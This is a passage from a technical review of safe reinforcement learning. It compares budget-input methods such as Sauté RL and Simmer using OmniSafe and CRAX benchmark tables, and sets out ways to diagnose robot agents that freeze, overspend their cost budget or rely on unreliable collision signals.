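The researchers calculated this for four algorithms without a budget input. On a task in which a humanoid robot has to run without going too fast, all four met the limit at the end of training, but three had broken it earlier. One of those three, P3O, overshot by more than the full budget on average. But it learned faster than the two Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, so it might suit training in simulation, though not on a real robot.

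Averages over episodes can also hide rare but severe harm. In a circling task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report mean costs of 5.0 and 4.5 for two of their agents. Each exceeded the budget of 25 in 0.2% of episodes, about ten in 5,000. But the average cost of those episodes was 26 for the first agent and 300 for the second. A designer should therefore report how often the agent exceeds the budget, the mean cost when it does, and the cost of the worst episode.

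### Budget inputs in the OmniSafe benchmark

The papers that introduced Sauté RL and Simmer reported good results for both. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page from the developers of the OmniSafe software library, gives less favourable figures. It covers PPOSaute and TRPOSaute, which apply the Sauté wrapper to PPO and TRPO, and two versions of Simmer with a feedback controller. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25.

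Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, describe the tasks. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns more by running faster but incurs a cost above a speed limit. The goal and button tasks are versions of those in Safety Gym, with fragile vases among the possible sources of cost. Each cell gives the mean reward and then the mean cost:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPOSaute | TRPOSaute | PPO Simmer | TRPO Simmer |
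|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 3,262; 12.1 | 3,099; 14.1 | 2,979; 16.8 | 2,508; 8.0 | 2,945; 16.2 | 3,019; 16.5 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,946; 3.4 | 2,786; 4.7 | 2,901; 16.2 | 2,522; 7.6 | 2,922; 16.1 | 2,738; 16.4 |
| Hopper velocity | 962; 14.0 | 1,714; 13.4 | 1,651; 17.9 | 1,368; 10.4 | 1,700; 17.0 | 1,608; 16.3 |
| Humanoid velocity | 6,624; 5.9 | 6,465; 0.2 | 6,401; 17.1 | 5,759; 15.8 | 6,402; 11.1 | 6,411; 13.0 |
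| Swimmer velocity | 64.7; 28.0 | 65.3; 18.2 | 35.6; 3.4 | 34.7; 10.2 | 77.5; 1.0 | 51.4; 0.0 |
| Walker velocity | 2,982; 13.5 | 2,075; 21.9 | 2,411; 18.9 | 2,549; 13.2 | 3,188; 17.1 | 3,157; 17.1 |
| Car, goal 1 | 13.3; 21.7 | 25.5; 43.3 | 7.1; 21.7 | 16.7; 23.6 | 8.5; 19.0 | 15.1; 23.2 |
| Car, goal 2 | 1.6; 13.8 | 3.6; 32.7 | 0.9; 20.0 | 1.8; 31.5 | 1.0; 27.3 | 0.9; 26.7 |
| Car, button 1 | 0.3; 55.5 | 0.8; 37.9 | −1.7; 51.9 | −2.0; 6.2 | −0.6; 49.1 | −1.2; 17.3 |
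| Car, button 2 | 0.8; 47.9 | 0.2; 48.6 | −1.9; 47.3 | −2.6; 74.6 | −1.3; 52.3 | −1.0; 20.4 |
| Point, goal 1 | 13.0; 25.8 | 20.5; 28.8 | 7.1; 20.0 | 16.2; 29.9 | 8.3; 25.3 | 11.6; 30.0 |
| Point, goal 2 | 2.0; 41.2 | 2.5; 40.8 | 0.8; 14.1 | 1.6; 19.0 | 0.6; 12.4 | 1.6; 14.9 |
| Point, button 1 | 4.6; 20.8 | 4.0; 40.0 | −1.5; 22.6 | −3.1; 9.0 | −2.0; 12.8 | −1.4; 2.1 |
| Point, button 2 | 0.9; 33.7 | 5.1; 48.9 | −1.4; 12.0 | −2.6; 17.3 | −1.7; 7.9 | −1.7; 6.7 |

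On the velocity tasks, all four budget methods kept their mean cost within the limit. PPOSaute's costs also varied less than PPO-Lagrangian's, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.4 compared with 4.1 to 19.3.

On the eight goal and button tasks, PPOSaute met the limit on average in six, PPO-Lagrangian in three and CPO in none. But PPOSaute's return was about half of PPO-Lagrangian's on the two easier goal tasks, and all four budget methods had a negative return on every button task. An agent with a negative return has made essentially no progress, so its low cost is weak evidence of safe behaviour.

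The Sauté agents were designed to stay within the cost limit almost surely, but they didn't. On the easier goal task with the point robot, PPOSaute's cost was 20.0 with a standard deviation of 21.9. Costs can't be negative, so with a standard deviation that large, some results must have exceeded the limit of 25.

OmniSafe also examines violations during training. On four tasks with five seeds, it plots the safety cost of every training episode for PPOSaute, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, and CUP, which projects each policy update back towards the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's episode costs had large extremes. PPOSaute's extremes were smaller, and more of its episodes stayed within the limit.

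However, the developers first removed all data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, including episodes that a study of extremes should count. In the circling task with ten overruns averaging 300, this filter would remove the worst overruns. The case study is therefore better evidence about ordinary fluctuations than about rare disasters.

### Sauté RL on the CRAX tasks

Tomilin and colleagues ran their own version of PPO with Sauté RL on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds, 500 million steps and a cost limit of 25. Its mean cost met the limit in only six of the 24 settings, compared with 23 for PPO-Lagrangian. Plain PPO, which ignores costs, also met the limit in three of those six. It exceeded the limit in the other three, which were the three difficulty levels of a task where a robot arm reaches for a target among hazards.

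Much of this failure probably comes from the settings. The researchers varied two of them with three seeds each. These are the results for a point robot that has to reach goals and for the robot arm:

| Budget discount, penalty | Point robot: return, cost | Robot arm: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, −1 | 36.9, 99.8 | 194.4, 102.2 |
| 0.99, −1 (default) | 34.6, 93.6 | 24.8, 12.1 |
| 0.999, −1 | −0.6, 0.2 | 34.4, 11.4 |
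| 0.99, −5 | 20.1, 92.8 | −27.7, 8.8 |
| 0.99, −20 | −11.2, 12.2 | −135.3, 7.9 |

A discounted budget can allow much more total cost than its limit suggests. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that incurs a steady cost of 0.25 per step has a discounted total of 25, but its actual total over 1,000 steps is 250. Unless the code converts the limit first, the point robot could incur a cost of 94 and rarely receive a penalty. No version in the sweep used a discount of 1, the setting in the original Sauté RL experiments.

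The arm's reward formula has no negative terms, so a return of −135.3 must include the safety penalties. The reported returns therefore understate how well the arm did its task. The same listed settings gave a return of 176.6 and a cost of 6.2 in the main comparison. Both runs met the limit, but the sevenfold gap in return makes it hard to rank the method on this task.

### When one violation uses up the budget

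Mani and colleagues included plain Sauté RL in their tests of the steps-to-cost signal, with five seeds. Here it is beside CPO and beside the version with the added signal:

| Measure | CPO | Sauté RL | Sauté RL with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: return | 6.25 ± 3.28 | 3.63 ± 1.73 | 4.46 ± 1.25 |
| Goal: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.08 ± 0.02 | 1.05 ± 0.01 |
| Buttons: return | 0.91 ± 0.70 | −1.45 ± 0.56 | −1.01 ± 0.61 |
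| Buttons: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 ± 0.06 | 1.09 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.01 |
| Hand: return | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 3,831 ± 1,783 | 4,094 ± 1,007 |
| Hand: failures in training | 6,667 ± 363 | 9,100 ± 2,557 | 6,316 ± 1,634 |
| Driving: success rate | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| Driving: cost in training | 2,715 ± 366 | 10,170 ± 1,196 | 8,682 ± 814 |

Sauté RL had low cost rates but also low returns in both Safety Gym and the OmniSafe benchmark. In driving, it did far worse than CPO, with a total cost of 10,170 compared with 2,715.

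Mani and colleagues suggest that the size of the budget explains the difference. The Safety Gym tasks allowed a cost of 10 per episode, so the remaining budget could fall gradually. The driving task allowed 1, which a single collision uses up. Until that collision, the budget input is constant, so the agent can't use it to tell an empty road from an imminent crash. In the hand task, dropping the pen ends the episode, so the input is the same at every decision the agent makes, and the task is an unintended version of the constant-input test.

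The hypothesis explains why the input was useless, but not why the agent did so much worse than CPO, which had no budget input. Sauté RL's flat penalty may be responsible, because it gives the agent no reason to avoid further collisions once the budget is gone, whereas CPO counts every collision. Comparing the number of collisions before and after the budget ran out would test this explanation.

The learned signal can change before the first accident. Adding it to the agent's state cut failures in the hand task by 31% and the cost in the driving task by 15%. These results support the hypothesis, though the driving cost was still more than three times that of plain CPO. Returns rose in every task, but by less than the spread between runs.

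### Diagnosing failures

#### The agent freezes

An agent that incurs almost no cost and earns almost no reward may be avoiding useful actions because of the penalty, or it may never have learned the task. To find out which, the designer can train it once without the penalty. If it still earns almost nothing, the penalty isn't the cause. If it now completes the task, the penalty may be too large, or the cost budget may be below the minimum needed to complete the task safely.

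In the CRAX sweep, the point robot's cost and return both fell to about zero when the budget discount was 0.999. Raising the penalty from 1 to 20 per step also cut its cost sharply, but made the return negative.

A multiplier that can't fall has a similar effect. Moghimi and Ávila Pires require the expected excess over the budget to be zero. Since the excess is never negative, the multiplier can rise after an early accident but can't fall afterwards. With a budget of zero, their car had a return of 13.3. When they tolerated an average excess of 0.0001, the multiplier could fall again and the return rose to 28.4, while the mean cost rose from 0.8 to 1.8.

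The same agent also froze when it trained with too few starting budgets. The researchers kept a separate multiplier for each starting budget on a grid. For a budget of 5, the return was 0.1 with four grid points and 30.1 with 31 grid points. An engineer who saw only the frozen car might have blamed the budget input instead of the small number of training budgets.

Some agents become too cautious because early accidents discourage them from exploring. Tomilin and colleagues tried starting from a policy trained without any limit. On the hardest version of a walking task, the resulting agents made better use of their budget. On the reaching task, however, all but one of the algorithms broke the limit.

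#### The agent spends its whole budget

In the velocity tasks, Moghimi and Ávila Pires saw agents run too fast at the beginning, use up their budget and then slow down. The objective permits this because cost below the budget brings no penalty. Returns were similar at all budgets, and for three of the robots a larger budget sometimes lowered the return. The researchers suspect that the change in speed made the robots less stable.

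To test whether the signal helped, a designer can plot the remaining budget over time and run the trained policy with several starting budgets. If the return hardly changes between them, the agent should get a smaller budget. If the agent should also avoid cost that doesn't help it, the reward needs to include a small penalty for each unit of cost.

When several kinds of harm share one budget, splitting it into separate budgets can show how much return the agent gains from being allowed each kind. Moghimi and Ávila Pires set separate budgets for a car that could enter hazards, touch vases or move them. With all three budgets at zero, the return was −0.3. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 brought it to 2.4, and raising only the budget for moving vases brought it to 6.6. With a budget of 15 for each kind, the car had a return of 14.2 and a total cost of 12.5. The agent with a single budget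 of 25 had a return of 12.5 and a total cost of 17.2.

#### The agent behaves erratically after an overrun

Under Sauté RL's flat penalty, all actions have the same value once the budget is gone, provided they don't affect when the episode ends. Any differences between the learner's estimates of those values are noise, and the policy can drift towards any of these actions. If an action ends the episode, the agent has a reason to take it, because this stops the penalties. For example, a walking robot might throw itself to the ground if falling ends the episode.

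A designer can look for this by starting test episodes with the budget already slightly overspent and measuring the harm per step. If the agent does much more harm per step than when it has budget left, the penalty should grow with each new unit of harm, as in Jiang and colleagues' method.

Ending an episode when it reaches the cost limit hides the problem without solving it. The OmniSafe tables include two versions of a method that does this, and their mean costs lie between 23 and 25 on all four button tasks and both harder goal tasks. Those figures result from the cut-off, so they don't show what the robot would have done next.

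#### The signal is wrong or missing in deployment

A policy can do well in training for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that a network trained to copy an expert's recorded actions can perform worse when given more information, because it may rely on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. The problem appeared in standard control tasks and in realistic driving.

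The previous action is a common source of error. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) explains that an expert's successive actions are so similar that a network can predict most of them by repeating the last one. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and then fail when someone moves the bowl. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds that more recordings can make such an error worse.

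Time to collision could mislead a driving agent in the same way. When a human driver brakes, the closing speed falls and the time to collision rises. A network trained on recordings of human drivers might therefore learn to brake when the time to collision is rising. It would then continue braking that had already begun but fail to start braking by itself.

An agent that learns by acting is less likely to rely on the wrong cue, because it experiences what happens when it does. De Haan and colleagues propose letting the learner interact with the environment as one remedy. But even this agent can come to depend on a signal that is perfect in the simulator and unreliable on the real robot. Before deployment, the designer should therefore test the agent with the signal frozen at its last value, delayed, made noisy or removed, and measure how the worst episodes change.

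A budget input is only as reliable as the cost detector behind it. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. Some navigation software detects a collision by checking whether the robot has failed to move. When the simulator let robots slide along walls, this check missed the contact in 78% to 88% of the episodes that had any. A budget based on this check would stay full while the robot scraped along a wall.

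Pham and colleagues also compared signals that might predict a collision within the next three steps. They took policy outputs such as the agent's uncertainty about its choice, the clearance measured by depth cameras, and a record of places where the robot had already got stuck. The scores below are the chance that a signal ranks a moment before a collision as riskier than a safe moment, so guessing gives 0.5:

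| Signal | All decisions | Only where the robot had not been stuck before |
|---|---|---|
| Policy outputs | 0.30–0.67 | 0.48–0.65 |
| Depth | 0.76–0.83 | 0.71–0.85 |
| Movement history | 0.86–0.98 | Gives no warning |

Movement history scored highest on the main set of routes because stuck robots kept pushing against the same obstacle. It can't warn of the first collision, and neither can a remaining budget. Depth can warn of a first collision, but it misses boundaries with no visible surface. The policy outputs were unreliable, and for some agents a higher value meant less danger.

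The researchers used depth and history to block forward steps, without retraining the policies or giving them the signals as inputs. They then removed each signal in turn for one agent, in a simulator that didn't allow sliding:

| Signals in use | Reached goal | Reached goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Movement history | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth | 52.9% | 39.2% |
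| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% |

The history signal helped stuck robots get free, and the depth signal prevented first collisions. A designer who measured only the success rate would have discarded the depth signal, even though it produced the whole gain in collision-free trips.
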